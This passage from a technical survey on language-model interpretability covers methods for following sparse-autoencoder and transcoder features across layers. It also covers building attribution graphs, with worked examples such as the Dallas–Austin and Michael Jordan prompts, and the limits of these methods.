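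A language model judged the pairs by comparing written descriptions of the features. In the first layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning, and the share rose only after layer 10. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity faded gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. By this method, a China feature at layer 10 might have a recognisable successor at layer 15, but a link between layers 3 and 8 would be hard to establish. The poor matches in early layers may be partly due to the dictionaries. The one for layer 2 had 141 active features on average and the one for layer 3 had 59, and dictionaries with closer averages gave better results.

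Balagansky and colleagues also skipped a layer and used the matched features to predict the stream after it. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But passing on the previous layer's reconstruction without any matching eventually did just as well, so the test mainly shows that neighbouring stream vectors are similar.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features by when they activate rather than by their direction. They ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and counted a feature as passed through if its activation correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of a feature in the next layer. A feature for panic passed through at every step from layer 0 to layer 6. At each layer, more than half of the features had no such match in the next, and in later layers the share reached 80%. The cut-off is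 strict, so a feature whose meaning narrowed slightly would count as having disappeared.

Correlation also can't show that the earlier feature causes the later one to fire. Two China features could fire together because each responds independently to the word "China". When Balcells and colleagues ablated earlier features, the effects on later ones were only weakly related to the correlations.

### Features that are carried over, processed or new

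A feature in the stream after some layer could come from the stream before it, from the layer's attention output, or from its MLP output. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compared each feature's direction v with the dictionaries for all of these places and recorded the best match in each:

s(P) = largest value (over k) of v · vₖ(P)

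They then labelled the feature according to where it had a close match, with separate cut-offs for each layer:

| Match in the previous stream | Match in attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over |
| High | High | Processed by the layer |
| Low | High | Newly created |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph, which follows a feature through all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Laptev and colleagues built the graphs from short steps because meanings change too much between distant layers to compare them directly.

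Laptev and colleagues first checked whether matched features fire on the same tokens, using web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. In layers 0 to 5, the origins of many features were unclear. From layer 16 onwards, a growing share of features had an active match only in the previous layer's residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer had an active match only in the MLP output. Late layers of Gemma 2 2B therefore seem to create fewer new features. This need not contradict the 80% that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, because Laptev and colleagues accepted the best match whenever it was active, a much looser standard than a correlation of 0.95.

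They next ran a causal test at layers 6, 12 and 18, removing a feature's match from the stream or from the layer's output and checking whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest match switched the feature off much more often than removing a random one of the five closest. Removing one match had less effect when a feature had active matches in several places than when it had only one. This would be expected if the stream carries part of a feature forward and the layer adds the rest.

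Finally, they steered the model along the flow graphs. To suppress scientific topics, they chose ten features at layer 3 and layers 18 to 24, traced their flows, and rescaled the linked features:

x′ = x + (r − 1) Σ fᵢvᵢ

Setting r = 0 removes the features, and r > 1 strengthens them. The suppression score was (1 − presence of the topic) × coherence of the text. Editing linked features across several layers scored higher than editing only the original ten features, and the result depended less on r. Strengthening features across layers usually made a topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

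These results show that flow graphs can find useful features to edit, but not whether those features are copies of one contribution or separate contributions. Edits can add up in either case, and several small edits to copies can amount to one large edit. Using the graphs also means editing more features, which may explain some of the improvement.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested how many causal links this kind of matching misses. They looked for triples of a stream feature s before a layer's MLP, a feature u in the MLP's output, and a stream feature t after the layer. Their score for candidates has the same form as the interaction I in the previous section, but uses average strengths over ordinary text instead of four controlled runs:

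score = [mean(t | s and u active) − mean(t | s active) − mean(t | u active) + mean(t)] / standard deviation of t

They then removed u's contribution wherever s and u were both active. In one layer of Pythia-160M, this changed t by at least two standard deviations for 38,125 of 262,735 triples. In 88% of those strong cases, neither s nor u had a cosine of 0.7 or more with t. Even with a cut-off of 0.4, neither matched t in 62% of them. But when u and t had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% of the triples showed a strong effect. A close match is therefore fairly good evidence of a causal link, but finding no close match is weak evidence that a feature is new.

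Cosine similarity did better in Gemma-3-4B, where 54% of the strong cases fell below the 0.7 cut-off and 19% fell below 0.4. However, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. The percentages also depend on how they chose and counted the triples, since the same u and t can appear with many different s.

The main ablation removed only the later feature, u, so it doesn't show that t depends on both features. In a smaller experiment, removing the earlier feature, s, lowered u by at least two standard deviations in 92% of 4,096 high-ranking pairs. An earlier China feature could therefore help produce a later one through the MLP, even if the two point in quite different directions.

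### Dictionaries shared across layers

If all layers shared a dictionary, researchers would not need to match features across layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. Each feature then has the same direction at every layer, and one can check at which layers it fires.

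They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Instead, a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, although that layer could differ from token to token. To measure this, they turned a feature's strengths on token t into a distribution over layers:

p(ℓ) = fᵢ(ℓ, t) / Σ (over all layers m) fᵢ(m, t)

If a feature fires equally at layers 3, 8 and 15, the variance of its layer number is about 24, and if it fires only at layer 8, the variance is 0. In Pythia models, a feature's variance on a single token was on average only about 1–10% of its variance across all tokens.

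This result suggests that a China feature seldom stays active from layer 3 to layer 15, but the method may understate how long features last. The SAE could use only 32 features per vector, and Lawson and colleagues rescaled all vectors to a common size. As the residual stream grows, an unchanged contribution becomes a smaller part of it and could drop out of the top 32 without any layer removing it. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, Khan and colleagues' figures imply that a fixed contribution's relative size at layer 24 is only 40% of what it was at layer 22.

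The directions that represent a concept may also change between layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by applying the tuned lens before the SAE. Features were then active at somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern remained.

A crosscoder allows for changing directions. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced this design in a preliminary research note. It reads several layers at once and gives each feature a single strength but a separate direction for each layer:

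fᵢ = max(0, Σ (over ℓ) kᵢ(ℓ) · x(ℓ) + cᵢ)

x(ℓ) ≈ Σ (over i) fᵢ vᵢ(ℓ) + b(ℓ)

The China concept can then count as one feature even if its direction rotates between layers 3 and 15. However, it counts as one because of how the method is designed. A feature can have a direction at every layer whether the model copies the concept from layer to layer or constructs it repeatedly. The feature also has only one strength per token, so it can't show whether the concept was weak at layer 3 and strong at layer 15 on a given token.

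*fmxcoders* (2026) reports that in standard crosscoders, a feature's directions have similar lengths across layers, but only one or two layers on average determine the feature's strength. A feature that appears to span layers 3 to 15 may therefore respond mostly to layer 8, and training may have fitted its directions in the other layers to whatever usually accompanies the layer 8 signal.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RouteSAE, which selects one layer for each token and feeds that layer's vector into a shared SAE. To select the layer, a small trained router adds up the stream vectors from layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, and uses the sum to score each layer. Shi and colleagues report that, with 64 active features, RouteSAE produced 22.5% more interpretable features than ordinary SAEs and had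 a 22.3% higher interpretability score. A router that chose layers at random sometimes produced even more features, but the number fell faster as they allowed more features to be active.

Their crosscoder produced only about 200 interpretable features, compared with more than 4,000 for RouteSAE. They caution that they built the crosscoder without official code, and that the activation cut-off they used to select features may not have suited it. RouteSAE also avoids the counting problem more than it solves it, because it reads one layer per token and so can't show whether "China" is represented at layers 3, 8 and 11 at the same time.

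Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, chose the layer by its estimated effect on the prediction, in the same model and range of layers. For each layer they calculated

score(ℓ) = (gradient of log p(next token) with respect to x(ℓ)) · x(ℓ)

and trained a shared SAE on the vectors from the highest-scoring layers. With 64 active features, putting the reconstruction back into the model reduced its loss by 0.20, while RouteSAE's reconstruction increased it by 0.11. Zeng and colleagues explain this by saying that the SAE removes parts of the vector that are irrelevant to the prediction. But they used the actual next token to choose the layer, even during evaluation, so the choice may give the model some information about the right answer. That makes the comparison with RouteSAE hard to interpret.

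The most direct attempt to separate old information from new is *ReSAE*. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from one selected layer to the next and trained the later SAE only on what the map failed to predict:

new part = x(later) − [A · x(earlier) + c]

The researchers compared these SAEs with ordinary ones on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. The new SAEs had fewer near-duplicate directions. They also kept the model's loss closer to its original value when the researchers replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions computed from the normal run. When each replacement instead affected the inputs to the next, the new SAEs did better with 160 or 320 active features, but ordinary SAEs did better with very few.

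Poduval and colleagues also compared the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages:

overinteraction = loss increase(all layers replaced) − Σ loss increase(one layer replaced)

For ordinary SAEs, this value was strongly negative, especially with few active features. That may be because several dictionaries miss the same information, so the separate tests count its loss once per layer. With at least 80 active features, the new SAEs brought the value much closer to zero. However, a linear map can also predict information that the model added rather than copied. For example, if an MLP adds an Asia direction in proportion to the China direction, the map can predict that addition, and *ReSAE* would treat it as old information.

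### Concepts built up over several layers

Cross-layer superposition is the idea that a few features active at different layers together encode one concept. Lawson and colleagues trace it to Templeton and colleagues and to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). If the idea is right, a dictionary for one layer may contain only part of the concept.

Suppose three MLPs add 1, 2 and 1 along a basketball direction at the token "Jordan", for a final strength of 4. A dictionary trained on a single MLP's output can capture at most half of that. If such a dictionary's basketball feature fires only above 1.5, it would miss the first or third contribution. A dictionary trained on the residual stream can capture the full 4 after the third MLP, but only part of it earlier. A cross-layer transcoder could represent all three contributions as one feature.

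Two studies give some evidence for this kind of gradual construction. In the athlete study, the sport became easier to read over several MLPs, and no single layer provided the whole answer. Balcells and colleagues found a layer 2 feature for Estonia that almost never fired unless two layer 1 features did, one for the Baltic region and one mostly for Estonian places. Neither shows one concept spread, in the strict sense, over features at different layers, because the athlete study didn't use dictionaries and the Estonia result is a correlation.

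To separate construction from copying, one can split the input to a later feature by layer. An SAE feature at layer 8 computes kᵢ · x(8) before it applies its threshold, and x(8) is a running sum, so

kᵢ · x(8) = kᵢ · x(3) + Σ (over m = 4 … 8) kᵢ · [attention output(m) + MLP output(m)]

If the stream only copies the China feature from layer 3, nearly all of the total comes from the first term. If later layers build the concept up, the terms in the sum are substantial and mostly positive. Large terms with opposite signs would suggest that one layer partly cancels the concept and another restores it. The results of Patrawala and colleagues make this plausible.

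This doesn't show whether the later additions depend on the earlier feature. For that, one would remove the feature after layer 3 and measure the layer 8 feature twice, first with the outputs of layers 4 to 8 held at their normal values and then with those layers free to respond. With invented numbers, and a normal strength of 4 at layer 8, the possible results are:

| Between layers 3 and 8 | From layer 3 | Added later | Strength after removal, outputs fixed | Strength after removal, layers free |
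|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent additions | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Additions that depend on the early feature | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish copying from dependent additions, because both give the same result when the layers are free to respond. The ablations by Laptev and colleagues and by Droste and colleagues covered single layers. Over a gap as wide as layers 3 to 15, the early feature could also act through other token positions, so the fixed run would also have to hold the outputs at those positions constant.

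## Tracing features through all layers on one prompt

The fixed and free runs just described follow one feature across a few layers. Explaining a whole answer would require knowing how each active feature affects every later one. With about 90 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has roughly 900 features and several hundred thousand pairs, too many to test with separate runs. Circuit tracing avoids most of these runs by building a substitute for the model in which one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product.

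### Why transcoders suit tracing better than SAEs

An SAE splits the vector that a layer reads or produces into features, but doesn't explain how the layer computes its output. Suppose a residual stream SAE at layer 8 has a Texas feature and another at layer 9 has an Austin feature. Part of the Texas feature's effect on the Austin feature passes through the MLP in layer 9. Because the MLP is nonlinear, that part depends on everything else in the vector, so a gradient measured on one prompt may no longer describe the effect once another feature changes.

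A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can take the MLP's place. Feature j reads the stream before the MLP with a vector kⱼ and adds a direction vⱼ after it. The only nonlinear step left is the feature's own threshold. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the direct attribution from feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, as

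attribution(i → j) = fᵢ × (vᵢ · kⱼ)

The strength fᵢ depends on the prompt, but the dot product vᵢ · kⱼ depends only on the transcoders' weights. If fᵢ is 4 and vᵢ · kⱼ is 0.5, feature i adds 2 to the input of feature j, regardless of which other features are active.

If researchers train a separate transcoder for each MLP, the same concept may reappear at every layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a model should complete with "Denmark". Per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced to features at layer 1.

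### How a cross-layer transcoder works

A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let r(ℓ) be the stream that the MLP in layer ℓ reads. A feature i at that layer has the strength

fᵢ = JumpReLU(kᵢ · r(ℓ))

JumpReLU keeps a value that is above the feature's threshold and sets any other value to zero. The feature has a separate direction vᵢ(m) for each layer m that it writes to. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer m adds up the contributions of all features that read at layer m or earlier:

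ŷ(m) = Σ (over features i at layers 1 … m) fᵢ vᵢ(m)

Training makes these estimates accurate while keeping few features active. With y(m) for the true MLP output, it minimises

loss = Σ (over m) ‖ŷ(m) − y(m)‖² + λ Σ (over i) tanh(c · ‖Vᵢ‖ · fᵢ)

Vᵢ joins all the directions of feature i into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. Measuring length this way adds little penalty when a feature writes to many layers, which matters for an objection discussed below.

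Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

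### From the replacement model to an attribution graph

A *replacement model* uses the CLT's estimate in place of every MLP output, while attention runs as usual. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial ones, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. The mismatches are partly due to errors compounding across layers, as each layer receives a slightly wrong input and passes on a worse one.

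For a single prompt, one can remove the mismatch. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model and record its attention weights, its normalisation divisors σ and its MLP outputs. They then hold the attention weights and divisors at these values and add the CLT's error back at each layer m and token t:

MLP output used = ŷ(m, t) + [y(m, t) − ŷ(m, t)]

The result, the *local replacement model*, has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on this prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would produce it even if the CLT's features were useless.

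An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Each edge is the source's activation times a virtual weight. For a source feature s at layer ℓₛ and a target feature t at layer ℓₜ:

A(s → t) = fₛ × Σ (over m = ℓₛ … ℓₜ − 1) vₛ(m) · J(m → t) · kₜ

J(m → t) is the linear map from the source's position after layer m to the target's position at layer ℓₜ. It sums all paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, excluding those that pass through other features. For an edge to an output token, the token's unembedding column u(w) replaces kₜ.

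Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature at "Dallas" has a strength of 5, reads at layer 4 and writes to layers 4, 6 and 12. One head in layer 10 copies from "Dallas" to "is" with an attention weight of 0.4. After the head's matrix transforms them, the directions written at layers 4 and 6 have dot products of 0.3 and 0.2 with the reading vector of a layer 15 feature at "is". The edge weight is 5 × 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1. The layer 12 contribution does not count because it enters the stream after the head has copied at layer 10.

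The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold. An indirect influence appears as a path of several edges, for example from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum for all edges into the same node. In the resulting matrix Ā, each edge is a share of its target's input. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's influence, and the total over paths of every length is

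B = Ā + Ā² + Ā³ + … = (I − Ā)⁻¹ − I

If "say Austin" features supply half of the input to the "Austin" logit, and a Texas feature supplies 60% of the input to those features, the Texas feature has an influence of 0.3 through this path. By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500, and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

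For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report how the graph shrinks at different thresholds. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

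These percentages are shares of influence in the graph, not of the answer's logit or probability. Because the method uses absolute values, a feature that strongly opposes "Austin" counts as much as one that strongly supports it.

Researchers then group features with similar roles into supernodes, usually by hand, although *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to automate this. The right grouping depends on the prompt. In "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this completion, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three features as one.

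Many graphs end with "say X" features, which promote a particular token ("say DAG") or a kind of token ("say a capital"). These labels can make the features sound more general than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A "say Austin" supernode may likewise consist of features that each promote "Austin" in only some contexts.

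### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains two paths to the answer. In the two-step path, Dallas features activate Texas features, and capital features separately activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin" features. The other path is a memorised link from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas.

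Information flows only forward, which limits where each group of features can act. "Dallas" is the second-to-last word, so if it is a single token, the Texas features can respond to it only there or at "is". The depths below are inferred from the rule that an edge must lead to a later reading layer and from the general tendency, reported by Ameisen and colleagues, for input features to be early and output features late. They were not measured for these groups.

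| Group | Possible position | Expected reading layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | "Dallas" or "is" | Early |
| Capital | "capital" or later | Early |
| Texas | "Dallas" or "is" | Later than the Dallas features that activate it |
| "Say a capital" | "capital" or later, but "is" for a direct effect on the answer | Later than the capital features, often late |
| "Say Austin" | "is" for a direct effect on the answer | Later than the features that activate it, often late |

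To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in the original model by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the capital features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed the Texas features. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give an answer that was not a capital.

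They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found California features playing the same role as the Texas ones. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas step can therefore determine the answer, but the swap doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. Some swaps with places that were not US states also changed the answer but needed larger activations.

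Some of the other results are less informative than they look. The interventions fix the attention weights, as well as the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. Below that layer, a change in the Dallas features must change the Texas features as the graph predicts, because the calculation is the same. Effects that pass through several steps beyond that layer can differ from the graph's predictions, and so can effects on the output, which Lindsey and colleagues consider the most important evidence.

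The size of an edge also doesn't tell you what would happen if you removed it. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from Texas and 3 from "say a capital". Its strength is 6, but removing either input drops it to 0. The two edges look like independent contributions, but the feature responds only when both inputs are present. Graphs can therefore contain the conjunctions that the additive account of recall leaves out, though you need to know the threshold or run an ablation to recognise them.

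### Michael Jordan and basketball

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", to which it assigns "basketball" a probability of 65%. One path starts at "plays" and "sport" and activates "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and activates basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

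These two paths resemble the relation heads and subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B. Some features, including those for Michael Jordan, also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit, so attention alone can carry part of their effect to the last token.

Suppressing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other group. Suppressing the intermediate basketball features also had a large effect. These results support the idea of two mostly separate paths, but they don't show that the paths' effects add. Showing that would require suppressing both groups in the same run.

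The graph is messier at the name itself. A layer 1 feature activates on the pair "Michael Jordan", earlier than the MLPs that did most of the sport lookup in the athlete study. The same supernode contains features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and features with several unrelated meanings, including one that activates more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues included these because they were relevant on this prompt.

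### A CLT feature's layer is where it reads

A CLT feature's layer is only where it reads from the residual stream. Most of its effect may enter the stream much later, through its directions for later layers. A graph full of layer 1 features therefore doesn't show that the model finds its answer in layer 1.

Suppose a contribution towards "Beijing" at the last token grows over three MLPs, which add 0.5, 0.5 and 2 to the logit at layers 3, 10 and 20. If the strength at layer 3 predicts all three, the dictionaries could describe them as follows:

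| Dictionary | Layers of the features | Direct effect on "Beijing" |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 3 | 3.0 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 3, 10, 20 | 0.5, 0.5, 2.0 |
| Residual stream SAEs | 3, 10, 20 | 0.5, 1.0, 3.0 |

All three rows describe the same model, but a plot of effect by feature layer would put all of the effect at layer 3 for the CLT and most of it at layer 20 for the others. The larger direct effects of late features in Cho and colleagues' SAE study therefore don't conflict with a CLT graph dominated by early features. For a fair comparison, one could split a CLT feature's effect by the layer m where it enters the residual stream, fᵢ (vᵢ(m) · u(w)), and compare the result with per-layer transcoders. For SAEs, one would also have to count only what each layer adds to the stream.

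Ameisen and colleagues suggest that models often have to amplify the same concept repeatedly to keep it readable as the residual stream grows. A CLT can represent this repeated amplification with one feature. They compared two graphs for the same prompt about capitals, each built with a dictionary of 10 million features. The average path from a prompt token to the output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

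Writing to many layers also complicates interventions. If a layer 1 feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the model's output at layer 3 partly depends on its output at layer 2, adding the feature's direction at both layers during a run can count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting by computing the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed up to a chosen layer. The measured effect then depends on which layer they choose. In the acronym example, "Analytics" features work mainly through "say" features in layer 13 and beyond. If the fixed range extends past those layers, the "say" features can no longer change in response, and the measured effect should shrink.

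### Why the model attended where it did

Freezing attention makes the edges linear, but it also removes part of the explanation. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" features at the earlier name support the answer "Sally", but not why the model attended to that name. Ameisen and colleagues say many of their graphs are essentially useless for this reason.

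The same problem can arise when a model recalls simple facts. Ferrando and colleagues found that an unknown-entity feature makes later heads attend less to an entity. An attribution graph would include any attributes those heads still copied, but not the feature's effect on how much they copied. The interventions can't reveal this effect either, because they also keep attention fixed.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover it. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the vector at the receiving position q and the vector at the position p that it reads from. If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into pairs:

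score(q, p) = Σ (over i at q, j at p) fᵢ fⱼ (vᵢ · W_QK · vⱼ) + terms with constants and errors

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. A large term for a pair of features means that the two together increase the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, so it is clear which heads' scores to examine.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads responded partly to "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues made these features negative only where the heads compute their attention scores, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen.

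The example closest to factual recall was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The original graph showed that Haiku copied "B" from the correct option, but not how it identified that option. The new analysis showed that the attention heads attended to option B because of "correct answer" features at its tokens. Suppressing these features at option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

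Two transcoder features several layers apart can interact through an enormous number of attention head sequences, so Kamath and colleagues' extension uses residual stream SAEs at every layer instead. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, but the extension loses some of the advantage of transcoders, because effects through MLPs are nonlinear again and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also explains attention scores, but the attention weights depend on how each score compares with the scores at all other positions. For example, a head may attend to "Dallas" partly because every other token has a low score.

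### Steps that a CLT can skip

A CLT can reproduce an MLP's output without computing it in the same way. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrates this with a toy model whose algorithm is known because the researchers set the weights by hand. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which either XOR can be true:

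e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

output = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

For a = +1, b = −1, c = +1 and d = −1, both XORs are true, so e and g are 1 and the output is 1. If only one XOR is true, the output is 0. The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the layers perfectly. But the CLT used no features in the second layer. Its eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final result directly. A graph based on this CLT would go straight from the inputs to the output, skipping the intermediate values that the real model needs. The per-layer transcoders did use a second-layer feature that read those values.

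According to the post, the sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. The penalty uses the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's directions. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, this length is √4 = 2 times that for one layer, while four separate features would have a combined length of 4 times that for one layer. Once an early feature is active, using it to write the results of later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

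In GPT-2 small, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way did not. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output token came from CLT features in layers 0 and 1, whereas the contribution from per-layer transcoder features grew roughly evenly with depth. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a CLT that correctly merged amplification chains would also shift contributions to early reading layers.

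In their case study of the MIT software licence, Gemma 2 2B correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With per-layer transcoders, the prediction depended on two groups of features, one for forms of "sell" and one for present-tense verbs in lists. The verb features also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Weak negative steering of the verb features changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph, which suggested pure memorisation.

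But nobody knows the model's true algorithm here, and the post acknowledges that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. A commenter objected that the CLT may have missed one feature in this case. The toy result may also not apply to language, since a lookup table is feasible for 16 inputs but not for all the sentences a model might process.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noted a similar risk. In the Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT graph did not. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the CLT has left out a real process. CLTs don't skip every intermediate step, though. In the Dallas example, the graph contained Texas, and swapping it for California changed the answer.

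Their broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement became much worse over more layers. By this measure, per-layer transcoders were about as faithful as CLTs, so switching to them would not clearly solve the problem.

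The LessWrong post proposes penalising each layer's direction separately, which would remove the smaller penalty for writing to many layers. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Comparing fixed and free later layers, as in the previous section, would test more directly whether the CLT has skipped a step in a particular graph.

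### Error terms and inactive features

Error terms let the local replacement model match the original exactly, but they have no incoming edges. If an error term at "Dallas" activates a Texas feature, the graph can't show where that information came from. Ameisen and colleagues found an extreme case in a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the refusal features became active. SAEs leave similar errors.

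The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output follows unbroken paths from the prompt's tokens rather than starting from an error term. On one prompt, it was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders, although completeness was nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Completeness gives partial credit when most of a node's inputs are features, while a single error along a path reduces the replacement score. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces an open library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the models, prompts and training differ.

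Graphs also leave out inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that known entities suppress. When fully suppressed, these features have a strength of zero and don't appear in the graph, even though their absence may be why the model answers. Finding them requires comparing the prompt with another, such as one about the invented person "Michael Batkin".

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

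### A check against a known circuit

A test case comes from earlier work by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the missing number should be greater than 11. They found MLP neurons that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

The interpretability company Goodfire tested whether a CLT would find the same mechanism. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, it trained a CLT with 589,824 features across GPT-2 small's 12 layers. About 79 were active per token, and the CLT reached a token accuracy of 59%. Goodfire built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs, and measured their effects for about 100 starting years. Since a CLT feature writes to many layers, Goodfire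 added its directions together before comparing them with the output token:

direct contribution(i, w) = fᵢ × [Σ (over m = ℓ … L) vᵢ(m)] · u(w)

As expected, the graph had many features leading from "11" to the last token, with the greatest concentration in later layers. Several features promoted larger numbers, but often not in the way the known neurons do. The strongest feature for the output "18", at layer 8, promoted years above 12, and especially above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even if the starting year were 1790.

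Other features covered only a narrow range. One was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted answers from about 10 to 30, and another was active only for 11. Goodfire suggests that many such features could cover different starting years, which would make the computation more like a lookup table than a general comparison. A third feature ranked 14th of 137 even though it promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

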